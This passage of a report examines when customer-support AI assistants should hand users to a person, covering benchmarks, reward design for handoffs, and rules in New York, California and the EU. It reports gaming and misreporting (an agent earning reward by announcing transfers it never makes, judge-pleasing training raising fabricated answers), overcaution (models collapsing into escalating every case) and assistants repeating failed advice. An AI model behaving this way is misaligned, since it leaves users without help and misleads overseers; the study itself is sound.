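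Simulated users also make mistakes. When people reviewed conversations from *τ²-Bench*, they found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively. The telecom customer was probably more reliable because it operated a simulated phone, and software determined what it saw. The proposed test could give its customer a simulated router too, so that if the customer falsely claims to have reset it, the claim stays false throughout the conversation.

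Simulated customers who behave reliably may still be unrealistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses *τ-bench*, argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *τ²-Bench* includes a retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do worse with this character than with a patient office administrator. Simulated customers who have run out of standard answers should include people like the librarian, who may have tried both fixes without mentioning either. Some should simply leave, because a test in which every customer stays until the end can't detect silent abandonment.

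The most direct check is to run some of the same cases with real people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does with *τ-bench*. It replaces only the simulated customer and keeps the agent, tasks and scoring the same. An operator could do this on a small scale by asking staff from other departments to play customers with a faulty router. Each would get a description of what they had already tried, but no script, and could leave whenever they would have given up in real life.

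## Training assistants to escalate well

If a test shows that an assistant holds on to customers it can't help instead of passing them to a person, developers can change the prompt, train the model further or add code around it. Further training often has to undo a habit that earlier training created.

### Why ordinary training discourages handoffs

Many tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points if it answers and zero if it says it doesn't know, so guessing always scores better on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up because developers optimise them for tests like these, and call for changes to how the leading tests award points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited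 tests that score this way. It adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn this preference. Transferring a conversation to a person is neither a correct answer nor a confident one, so this training does little to encourage it.

Training a model to reason can make this worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compares four models before and after standard reinforcement learning. One declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before the training and 8% afterwards, and the other three also declined fewer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that they should have declined to answer definitively. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at declining, on average, and using a larger model helped little.

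Models may detect that they are stuck more often than they act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 similarly recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

The studies of unanswerable questions date from 2025, so their figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026. Declining a maths problem also differs from a handoff because it leaves the user with nothing.

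But support training can create the same incentive. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the company T-Tech trained to answer questions about a bank's referral bonuses. For each past conversation, the model wrote eight responses, and training made those that scored above the group average more likely. Written answers earned credit for accuracy and for covering points that staff had made. A handoff earned credit only if the customer's last message matched a word pattern for requesting a person, or if the case needed no help article and none of the eight responses had looked up customer records.

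Under the published formula, an accurate answer that completely missed the customer's need could still earn about 0.27 out of 1. If a customer had tried everything and said so, but hadn't asked for a person, the correct handoff could earn zero, and training would make such handoffs less likely.

The agent still did well in live service. In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, 80.8% of the agent's conversations closed without a person, compared with 63.3% for the older scripted bot. Repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%, down from 34.1%, and reviewers found errors in 9.3% of interactions, down from 25.9%. The gap in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 percentage points at two days to 2.9 at five, so the new agent may have delayed some returns rather than prevented them. The test also didn't include an agent that earned credit for correct handoffs, so we don't know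 how one would have compared.

Some companies report fewer transfers as an achievement. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that lowered the transfer rate by 6.6% and raised issue resolution by 23.67%. The rise in resolution makes it more plausible that the avoided transfers were unnecessary, but neither figure measures how many customers still needed a person.

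### Setting a reward for handoffs

Developers can correct the incentive by rewarding a handoff more than a failure but less than a success. Suppose a solved case earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0 and a handoff earns r. An attempt with a chance p of working earns p on average, so handing off is better whenever p is below r, which makes r the escalation threshold. If r is zero, handing off is never better than trying. An operator that considers a failure twice as bad as a handoff would set r at 0.5.

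*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for a model that can stop partway through its reasoning and leave the problem to a fallback. Developers can adjust the reward to change how often the model stops.

A penalty for wrong answers changes how confident an assistant must be for answering to earn more than declining. *TIAR* (2026) examines a common scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is above 0 only when p is above 50%. To raise that threshold to 75%, an operator would have to give a handoff a reward of 0.5.

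*TIAR* proposes a reward for declining that depends on p, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed. The reward is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds, which fits the formula 1 − 2p. This doesn't move the threshold, because the reward for declining exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below 50%. But it doubles the difference between the two choices, so the model gets a stronger signal on cases that are clearly easy or clearly hopeless.

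### Prompting and fine-tuning

An operator may be able to change a model's threshold for escalating without designing a reward. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%. They counted a decision as right if the model escalated when the accuracy stated in the case's hint was below 75%, or acted when it was above. The table shows the share of right decisions.

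| Model | Original prompt | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved little when it was only told the costs or only given room to reason, but it did much better with both. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. GPT-5-mini does some reasoning even at its lowest setting, which may explain why stating the costs alone helped it. The runs with more reasoning used a fifth as many scenarios per condition, so their results are less precise.

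DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. If the hint gives an accuracy of 91%, the error rate is 9%. When a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, acting is on average 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 times as bad as escalating, so the model should act. When a wrong action is 20 times as bad, the average rises to 1.8, so the model should escalate. The training covered three kinds of decision and six values for how bad a wrong action is relative to an escalation. Afterwards, the model was right in 98% to 100% of cases, including predictions of which film someone would prefer, which the training had left out.

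When the researchers removed the hint, the share of right decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually one between 75% and 85%. The made-up figures hardly mattered when a wrong action was 20 times as bad, because the threshold was 95% and any figure in that range led to an escalation. When a wrong action was four times as bad, the same figures nearly always led the model to act, but it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

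The fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not how to make one. A support assistant usually has to make its own, since nobody tells it that the next fix has a 31% chance of working for a customer who has already had two failures. An operator could calculate some of these chances from its records, by checking how often each fix worked after particular others had failed, and put them in the prompt. This should work for common faults, but rare ones will have too few past cases.

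Another option is to learn the estimate from results, as Shaikh did by training on runs labelled as successes or failures. In support, those labels have to show whether the customer's problem went away, which operators often don't know.

### The HiL-Bench training run

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask for missing information. They trained it separately on software engineering and database queries, using 120 tasks for each, and tested it on 30 held-out tasks of each kind.

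A question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a real gap in the task, and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated one that the simulated colleague had already answered. At the end, the model earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had uncovered. In a task with five gaps, a model that asked one good question about each would earn 2.5 points. If it also asked 15 irrelevant questions, it would earn 1.0. A model that asked a single good question would earn 0.5, so the reward favours asking too much over asking too little. With five gaps, another question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 17% chance of finding a new one.

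The trained model asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and completed more of the held-out tasks. It also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. The reward included nothing for completing a task, so the rise in completed tasks suggests that asking better questions helped. Trinh and colleagues show the gains in a chart without exact figures, and with 30 tasks of each kind the size of the gains would be uncertain anyway.

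They conclude that the model learned a general skill for detecting uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer between coding and database work supports this, but a model could have improved partly by learning the simpler rule that something is always missing. Every task contained three to five gaps, and the same simulated colleague answered the questions in both settings. A support assistant's training set should therefore include many ordinary cases in which it has no need to ask or escalate.

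The reward also depends on a list of gaps that people wrote for each task. To do the same in support, an operator would have to list the answers still open to each customer in its training cases.

### Data for recognising exhaustion

There seems to be no published account of an assistant trained specifically to recognise when the standard answers have run out, though several companies have tried some of what such training would need.

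Cases that staff eventually solved are an obvious source of training examples, but an agent that copied the staff's replies would learn to state things it couldn't check. Stoianov and colleagues compared 2,760 of these replies with the help articles and records available to T-Tech's agent. Those sources fully supported about three quarters of the factual claims, but only 55% of the replies had nothing left unresolved. Staff could see records and use procedures that the agent couldn't.

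The team removed the unsupported claims and trained a model on what remained. It addressed the customer's need in 55% of test cases, compared with 80% for a model trained on example runs by GPT-5.5. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that a useful reply may sometimes require the agent to end the conversation differently.

These replies could therefore help teach an assistant when to hand over, though nobody appears to have tried this. A case could become an example if a member of staff solved it with a record or power that the assistant lacks. T-Tech used the gaps to improve its articles and tools, which is better where possible, so an operator could do that first and label the remaining cases as handoffs. People would need to check the labels, because only 66% of the gaps that T-Tech's checking software flagged were real.

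Staff can also supply labels as they work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 staff gave feedback on AI-suggested replies in more than 5,000 live cases. They marked which reply they preferred, whether they used it, whether the articles it was based on were relevant and what knowledge was missing. After retraining, the share of relevant documents in the system's top 75 search results rose from 63% to 71%.

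Airbnb used this feedback to improve search and replies, not to decide when to escalate. But a note that knowledge was missing marks a case the approved material didn't cover, so it is close to a label for when the standard answers have run out. Reviewers agreed with more of these notes when staff wrote them during the conversation (76.5%) than when they wrote them afterwards (63.9%).

T-Tech has trained a model on staff feedback to decide when its customer support software should hand over to a person. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software first suggested actions to staff, who accepted or corrected them. The model, called a critic, learned from these decisions to predict whether an action was right. The software then carried out the actions that the critic scored highly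 and left the rest to staff. It completed 45% of sessions alone and reduced the time staff spent per customer by 39%, with no significant change in the quality of resolutions.

About 37% of rejections reflected a staff member's preference or an optional step, so a critic that treated every rejection as an error would learn to hand good actions over to a person. Staff also rejected about 15% of the software's suggestions to close a chat. Developers could filter out the rejections that only reflect preference and use the rest as examples of premature closure.

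Developers could also train on paired conversations like those in the test proposed earlier, though nobody appears to have done this to teach a model to recognise when the standard answers have run out. They could take a real case in which a restart and a reset had failed, then write a second version in which the customer had tried neither. Preference training would favour the handoff in the first version and the restart in the second. Each reply is right in only one version, so the model couldn't improve by always preferring the same one.

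As in that test, some pairs should vary the help articles instead of the customer's message. The developer should keep some problems entirely out of training and test on those, because otherwise a model could memorise which faults end in a handoff.

### Rewards for recognising exhaustion

A reward must depend on both whether a handoff was due and whether it happened. Mazza and Levi's method tests these separately, and a developer could use the result as a training signal. The method gives credit for keeping a case that doesn't need a person as well as for passing on one that does. It covers only the text, so a developer should add a check on the transfer tool. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by announcing transfers that it never makes. The grading rules in *MemComposer* treat a run as a false pass if it matched the target only because the agent transferred or abandoned the customer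 instead of solving the problem.

Training on repeat contact would bring the reward closer to what customers care about. T-Tech measured repeat contact but left it out of the reward, and using it remains a proposal. Repeat contact can't be the whole reward, because it misses customers who give up and don't come back. A safer reward would deduct points when a customer returns with the same problem and award points only when a customer confirms that the problem is gone.

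T-Tech's method compares eight new responses to the same past conversation, but the customer saw only the reply that staff sent. Nobody knows whether the customer would have returned after any of the eight. A developer could train another model to predict this from past cases, but the assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Offering a person at random, as described earlier, would provide better data for the prediction.

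A penalty for repeating failed advice is easier to set up, because software can compare each reply with the fixes the customer has reported trying. A full scheme might give 1 for a solved case, 0.5 for a handoff, 0 for a new fix that fails and −0.5 for repeating one that has already failed. The penalty should not apply when the assistant asks what happened when the customer tried a step. The software also has to compare meaning, not just wording, because a model could otherwise avoid the penalty by calling a restart "power cycling".

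The closest published experiment concerns tool calls rather than advice. In 5% to 7% of cases, one of T-Tech's models kept repeating a search or lookup that had returned nothing, despite a warning that it had already made the call. Stoianov and colleagues added training examples in which two repeated calls led to that warning. They trained the model only on what to do after the warning, so it didn't learn to make the repeated calls. In one version of the training, the model left the task and sent the customer back to general routing, and in another it continued with the case. The first version produced unsupported or rule-breaking answers less often (19.5% compared with 23.4%). The published comparison doesn't show how often the model still repeated calls, so it only indirectly supports training an assistant to stop repeating itself.

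### How training can go wrong

A model may learn to escalate everything, especially if it starts out weak. Suppose it solves 30% of the cases it attempts and scores 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a handoff. Attempting a case scores −0.4 on average, so training pushes the model towards handing over every case. Some training methods sample a group of responses to each case, say eight, and learn from the differences in their scores. Once all eight are handoffs, their scores are identical and the method gets no training signal. The model would then keep escalating every case, even if more practice could have raised its success rate to 80%.

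*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and notes that other researchers have run into an "abstention trap". Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this penalty may not prevent the collapse. *Knowing When to Quit*, for example, leaves the choice to stop out of the penalty because the original model never had that choice.

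Developers can reduce the risk by teaching the model to solve ordinary cases first and by requiring an attempt in some training runs. They can also reward both correct answers and accurate reports of confidence, and use a separate rule to determine when confidence is too low. The repair in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* is close to this approach. It scores confidence by the squared gap between the stated chance of success and the outcome, so stating a 90% chance for an answer that fails incurs nine times the penalty of stating 30%.

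A model can also learn to respond to keywords instead of the condition they usually indicate. T-Tech's reward comes close to teaching this directly, because one of the two ways to get credit for a handoff is a match with phrases that request a person. Rewording the training messages would help, and so would adding pairs of examples with the same customer message but different available answers.

Learning to please a model judge is harder to spot, because the scores improve. T-Tech trained one version of its agent to match templates of good staff replies. A judge that agreed reasonably well with people preferred this version in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In live service, the template-trained version closed 78.6% of conversations without a person, compared with 84.4% for the version the company chose. Reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared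 with 0.9% for the chosen version. The error rates are clearer evidence of a problem, because a lower closure rate could mean more correct handoffs.

ByteDance's results show a similar problem. From before training to the end of the first round of reinforcement learning, the judge's score for its strongest model's dialogue quality rose from 3.28 to 4.25 out of 5, but the rate of made-up or misused information on a test set also rose, from 24% to 38%. That rate fell to 20% only after Gao and colleagues retrained the model with specific penalties for such errors. A judge that rewards a warm, professional tone could similarly give a high score to an assistant that politely explains how to restart a router to someone who has already done it.

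Users may learn what triggers a transfer. If "I've tried everything" reliably brings a person, more people will write it, including some who haven't tried anything. A model retrained on those conversations could learn to discount the claim no matter who makes it. Training on simulated customers can have the same effect, since many of them follow a script that tells them to lie, according to the grading rules in *MemComposer*. Operators can avoid much of this by letting people ask for a person directly, so that nobody needs to exaggerate.

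Past understaffing can distort the labels. Suppose a broadband company has few staff in the evenings, so they take only urgent cases. Its records will show that most customers who reported dropped connections in the evening stayed with the assistant, and a model trained on those records would learn that this problem rarely needs a person. Labellers should not see how long the queue was when they judge whether each customer needed a person. The assistant can then take the current queue into account separately.

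Records of cases that staff handled also leave out everyone who gave up before reaching staff. T-Tech drew its test conversations from cases that the old bot had passed to staff, so the test left out customers the bot should have passed on but didn't. An operator that trains on similar records needs to add conversations in which the customer stopped replying, and have people review them.

Labels based on frustration would teach an assistant to hand over too late. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, staff struggled to restore service quality once software had detected frustration. A developer who trains on such conversations should move the label back to the point where the last useful answer failed.

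### Rules, classifiers and trained judgment

Fixed rules outside the model avoid most of these problems. They work from the first day, treat every customer the same and are easy to check. They suit conditions a developer can state exactly, such as a request for a person, a third identical tool call or, in Wu and colleagues' system, too many clarifying questions in a row. They are poorly suited to judgments such as whether a customer who gives a vague account really reset the router.

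Rules can also fail in unforeseen ways. According to Fin's research blog, the first version of Fin's escalation system had a rule against offering to bring in a person twice in a row. This would have spared customers repeated offers, but it could also have delayed a second offer to someone who had missed the first.

A separate classifier is more flexible because it can learn from examples, and an operator can change its threshold without retraining the model that writes the replies. Borovkov and colleagues found that their critic had about 4% better precision than a method based on the model's own confidence. They set its threshold so that staff would accept a target share of the approved actions, for example 90%. If results worsened for one type of problem, the system stopped automating that type and went back to asking staff.

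The critic worked in easier conditions than a customer-facing assistant would, because a member of staff was already supervising the session and handing over a step didn't put the customer in a queue. A classifier can also use only the information developers give it, and it needs new examples when articles or policies change. If it learned that a certain router fault always needs a person, it might keep transferring customers with that fault after the company had published a fix.

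Training the assistant itself is the most promising approach for unusual cases. The assistant can read a new article, compare it with what the customer has tried and ask a question when the answer is unclear. The HiL-Bench run suggests that such training can carry over to a different kind of work. But an operator can't easily inspect what the model has learned and may have to train and test again whenever it changes models.

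Operators can combine the three. Code should handle direct requests for a person and keep the list of failed fixes, a classifier can watch for conversations that resemble past missed escalations, and the assistant can propose a handoff when it has nothing useful left to suggest. If any of them can trigger a transfer, fewer people will get stuck, but there will be more unnecessary transfers. Three independent detectors that each catch 70% of the cases needing a person would together catch about 97%. If each also wrongly flagged 5% of the other cases, the combined system would wrongly flag about 14%. Real detectors' errors tend to overlap somewhat, so both figures would be lower in practice, and the operator should set the thresholds by testing the whole system.

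An operator with little data should probably start with the code and a prompt that states the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that such a prompt can help a reasoning model considerably. Meanwhile, the operator can collect labelled cases for training.

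## What an assistant owes a user it cannot help

Training an assistant to hand over at the right moment does little good if nobody can take the case. An operator may have told the assistant to avoid transfers, or the operator's staff may have gone home. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually has no staff who could take over a user's problem. In these cases the assistant can still tell the user that it can't solve the problem or transfer them to a person.

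Suppose the broadband company tells its assistant never to transfer a customer or mention the phone line, and a customer has tried both fixes on the help page without success. The assistant could suggest another restart and leave the customer to work out, perhaps half an hour later, that no better suggestion is coming. Or it could tell them now that it has no other fix.

### What developers' rules require

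Some companies that build language models publish rules for situations like this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Operators may restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow a restriction that seems strange if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. An operator can therefore limit Claude to billing questions without explaining why.

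The January 2026 text also lists protections that operators can't remove. Operators may limit how Claude helps users, but they may not turn it against them. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

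Under these rules, Claude could obey the broadband company's ban on transfers, but it would have to admit that it had no other fix. It couldn't say that the company has no phone line, because that would be a lie. It probably wouldn't have to volunteer the number, though, so the protection is fairly weak. Being free to look elsewhere may not help the customer, because only the broadband company can repair its own line. Anthropic also notes that some models it builds for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

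OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind its products, including those that other companies build on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An operator counts as a developer here, so its instructions normally outrank the user's but can't override the limits OpenAI reserves for itself. Under the 2025 text, a model was supposed to either help as well as it could within those limits or make clear where it was falling short. An assistant that suggests a third restart as if it might work comes close to breaking that rule.

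OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people want. Honesty and transparency seem to favour telling the broadband customer that the assistant has no more fixes to suggest. The five values are too broad to settle whether the assistant must also tell the customer whom to call when the operator has forbidden it.

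These documents describe what developers want from their models, and a model may behave differently. An operator or an outside tester could check by giving a model the broadband company's instructions, simulating a customer who reports that both fixes failed, and counting how often the model tells the customer it has no more fixes to suggest.

### Honesty, access and review

When the standard answers don't help, a user may want an honest statement that the assistant can't help, access to a person, or a person's review of a decision. An operator can provide one of these without the others. PayPal's assistant, for example, told Amy Pollick that it couldn't process her request but never connected her to anyone. People tend to lump the three together because a good member of staff can provide them all in one conversation.

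The case for honesty is the simplest. A user who knows that the assistant has nothing more to offer can decide whether to spend another ten minutes on it. Telling them takes one sentence and needs no staff, so the assistant can do it at any hour. It also gives a dishonest user nothing to exploit. More people will phone once they know, and an operator could object to that, but it would otherwise be saving money on customers who wrongly believe that help is on the way. A better objection is that the assistant's search may have missed the right article. It should therefore say that it has no other fix to suggest, rather than that the fault can't be fixed.

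Access to a person matters because some problems need powers or discretion that only staff have, and customers often can't tell in advance whether theirs is one. The California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human customer service, finds that being stuck with a chatbot can be especially harmful in urgent or sensitive matters such as disputed debts and healthcare. It also cites an Ipsos paper in which 85% of respondents said they usually need a person to solve their problem. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since people may remember failed chats better than successful ones.

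Operators object that access to a person is expensive, and that everybody waits longer if they don't hire more staff. Waits can grow much faster than demand. In the simplest standard queueing model, one member of staff serves customers who arrive at random and take ten minutes each on average. If that person is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 40 minutes. If demand rises by an eighth, the person is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 90 minutes. Larger teams have shorter queues, but their waits also climb steeply as they approach full capacity.

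An unlimited right to a person could hurt customers who have run out of other options, because they'd be queueing behind people who hadn't read the help page. Some customers will also abuse the right, for example by pressing one member of staff after another for a refund they aren't due. These are good reasons to give priority to customers who have run out of other options and to limit repeated demands about a settled question, but not to remove the route to a person entirely.

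Review concerns decisions, such as refusing a refund or closing an account, and requires someone who can look at the case again and change the outcome. Access to a person isn't enough if that person lacks this power. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a company that "simply staffed the dead end": a customer finally reaches a representative, but that person can't reverse the charge.

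A proper review takes longer than a chat, and operators can reasonably fear that everyone who gets an unfavourable decision will ask for one. They could limit reviews to decisions with serious effects and allow only one per decision. Operators may argue that staff are no more accurate than software. They can test this by having a separate expert check a sample of reviews. If reviewers almost never change a decision, the software may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving its output without checking it.

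The broadband customer mainly needs access, since there is no decision to review. The bereaved customer who wants a late fee waived needs someone with the authority to grant an exception. A sympathetic person who can only repeat the policy would not help.

### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would cover any company that does business in the city and uses a customer service system that leaves all or "substantially all" of the communication to technology. This includes old phone menus as well as AI assistants.

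Under rules proposed in New York City, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it failed to tell customers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

The rule would also ban what the city calls doom loops. As Brinsa explains, a business would break the rule by promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong answers. One poor reply presumably wouldn't count, but telling the broadband customer three times to restart the router, when they had already said that didn't work, plausibly would. The proposal is unusual because it covers repeated standard answers as well as the lack of a route to a person.

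If a business offered no such route, the city would presume that it was breaking the rule unless the business could show otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", after which the customer joins the queue for a person and learns roughly how long the wait will be.

When no staff are free, or the queue is far too long, a business could offer one of seven alternatives instead:

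- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

These options differ a lot in value. A business could choose either a promised callback, which keeps the case moving while the customer does something else, or a list of opening hours, which leaves the customer to come back and start again. Even the modest options would be an improvement for some people. Brinsa quotes an anonymous public comment by someone who had shouted at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes and wanted only a voicemail inbox.

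The city's reasons include billing errors, unauthorised charges and refunds that people can't obtain. It cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city also drew on the advocacy group's research with a centre at Columbia Law School.

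Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Gorgias puts the cost of a ticket handled by staff at $3.10, so $3,500 pays for about 1,130 tickets. A large company might not notice an occasional fine of that size, but it would if the city treated each affected customer as a separate violation. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. Another provision would bar businesses from using their reliance on a technology as a defense to any violation of the department's rules.

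Businesses would have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated interactions were resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure helps check the first, because containment rates reward closing cases early, but it doesn't count customers who give up for good. The required logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or got an alternative. The logs wouldn't show whether that person then corrected the charge, as the summary on Brinsa's site Chatbots Behaving Badly points out.

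The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, so the wording could still change. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters in October that the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that businesses would then get a transition period.

### California's law and the business objections

California acted on access before New York City did. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that the governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September. The city's administration, however, calls its own rule the first of its kind in the country, and Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, writes that New York could be the first place to protect people from these loops.

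That law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes a report from Ars Technica, a customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, though the company only has to make a good-faith effort to meet the 15-minute target. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. One Slashdot commenter predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer hadn't picked up. A record of each attempted call would make that harder.

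The fullest business case against such rules comes from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the April 2026 version of AB 1609. Some of its points against California's bill also apply to New York's rule. The California Assembly quotes its argument that strict time limits would raise costs and push staff to put speed before care. Calls take longer when an employee is new, there is a language barrier, or the caller isn't sure how to describe the problem. The coalition also argued that phone support can be less secure than online support, because staff have to verify who is calling and recordings often contain sensitive information.

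These objections are weaker against New York's proposal, which sets no time limit and lets a business answer by chat or email. The city's rule would apply to any company doing business there, which might still worry small businesses, but a shop with two employees could put up a contact form for very little money.

The coalition also wanted companies to remain free to have automated systems deal with a concern before the customer can ask for a person, which conflicts with New York's single step. Starting with an automated system makes sense for customers who have tried nothing, many of whom would get a faster answer from the assistant. But for customers who have tried everything, a compulsory automated stage is the problem the rule is meant to solve. Offering untried fixes while the customer waits in the queue, as suggested earlier, would serve both groups.

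Both sides had something to gain. The Communications Workers of America, a union that sponsored the California bill, argued that the bill would protect customers and warned that AI could displace union members.

### Access and review in other laws

European law treats access to a person separately from a person's review of a decision. EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services bought at a distance, for example online. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This lets consumers get an adequate explanation, so somebody choosing an insurance policy could ask what it excludes. The directive doesn't entitle consumers to have a person reconsider a rejected application.

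Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. An automated refusal of credit is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a suggestion to restart a router is far from it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision.

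Under Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, customers of large companies and of basic services such as energy have a right to speak to a person on request. Elliott contrasts the activity of US states with federal inaction. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced one federal proposal, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, in 2025.

| Measure | Reaching a person | Review of a decision |
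|---|---|---|
| New York City's proposal | One-step route, or a listed alternative when staff are busy or away | No |
| California's AB 1609 | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment | No |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Yes, for financial services sold at a distance | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | Only as part of contesting a decision | Yes, for significant automated decisions |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Yes, on request | Not its main concern |
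| Keep Call Centers in America Act (bill) | Transfer on request to a person in the United States | No |

If an automated system closes a customer's account, the customer may need two of these laws, one to get a person on the phone and another to make that person review the decision.

### Assistants with no staff behind them

None of the access rules does much for a person who asks a general-purpose assistant about a faulty router. The April version of AB 1609, for instance, covered chatbots that a business uses to support its own goods and services, and left out services with a free option. Yet Gartner's survey showed that customers use outside AI tools, such as general-purpose assistants, far more often than companies' own chatbots.

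A general-purpose assistant has no fixed set of answers, so it can always come up with another plausible suggestion. Because it never runs out of suggestions, it has to rely on its estimate of whether the next one will work.

The threshold from the earlier example still applies, but both delays now fall on the user. Suppose a failed attempt takes ten minutes and finding a technician takes an hour. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 10/(60 + 10), or about 14%. If a member of staff could take over in ten minutes, the threshold would be 50%. The assistant is therefore right to try some unlikely fixes that a company's assistant should skip. Since the time is the user's own, the assistant should tell them that the odds are poor and let them choose.

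When the assistant stops trying to fix the problem, it can still do part of the handoff, although the user has to make contact and nobody else has taken responsibility for the case. It can write a short note for the user to send to the company, describing the fault, each step the user has tried and what happened. It can also say who is likely to be able to help, such as the broadband company's network team rather than the router's maker. It should take any phone number from the company's own website, because an invented or fraudulent one could leave the user worse off than having no number.

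### When the referral has already failed

A referral can become a standard answer. Suppose somebody tells a general-purpose assistant that they feel hopeless, that they called a crisis line last week and it didn't help, and that months of therapy haven't helped either. The assistant replies with sympathy, the crisis line's number and a suggestion to see a therapist. That could be a good first reply to someone who hasn't sought help, but this person has already told the assistant that they tried both.

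OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

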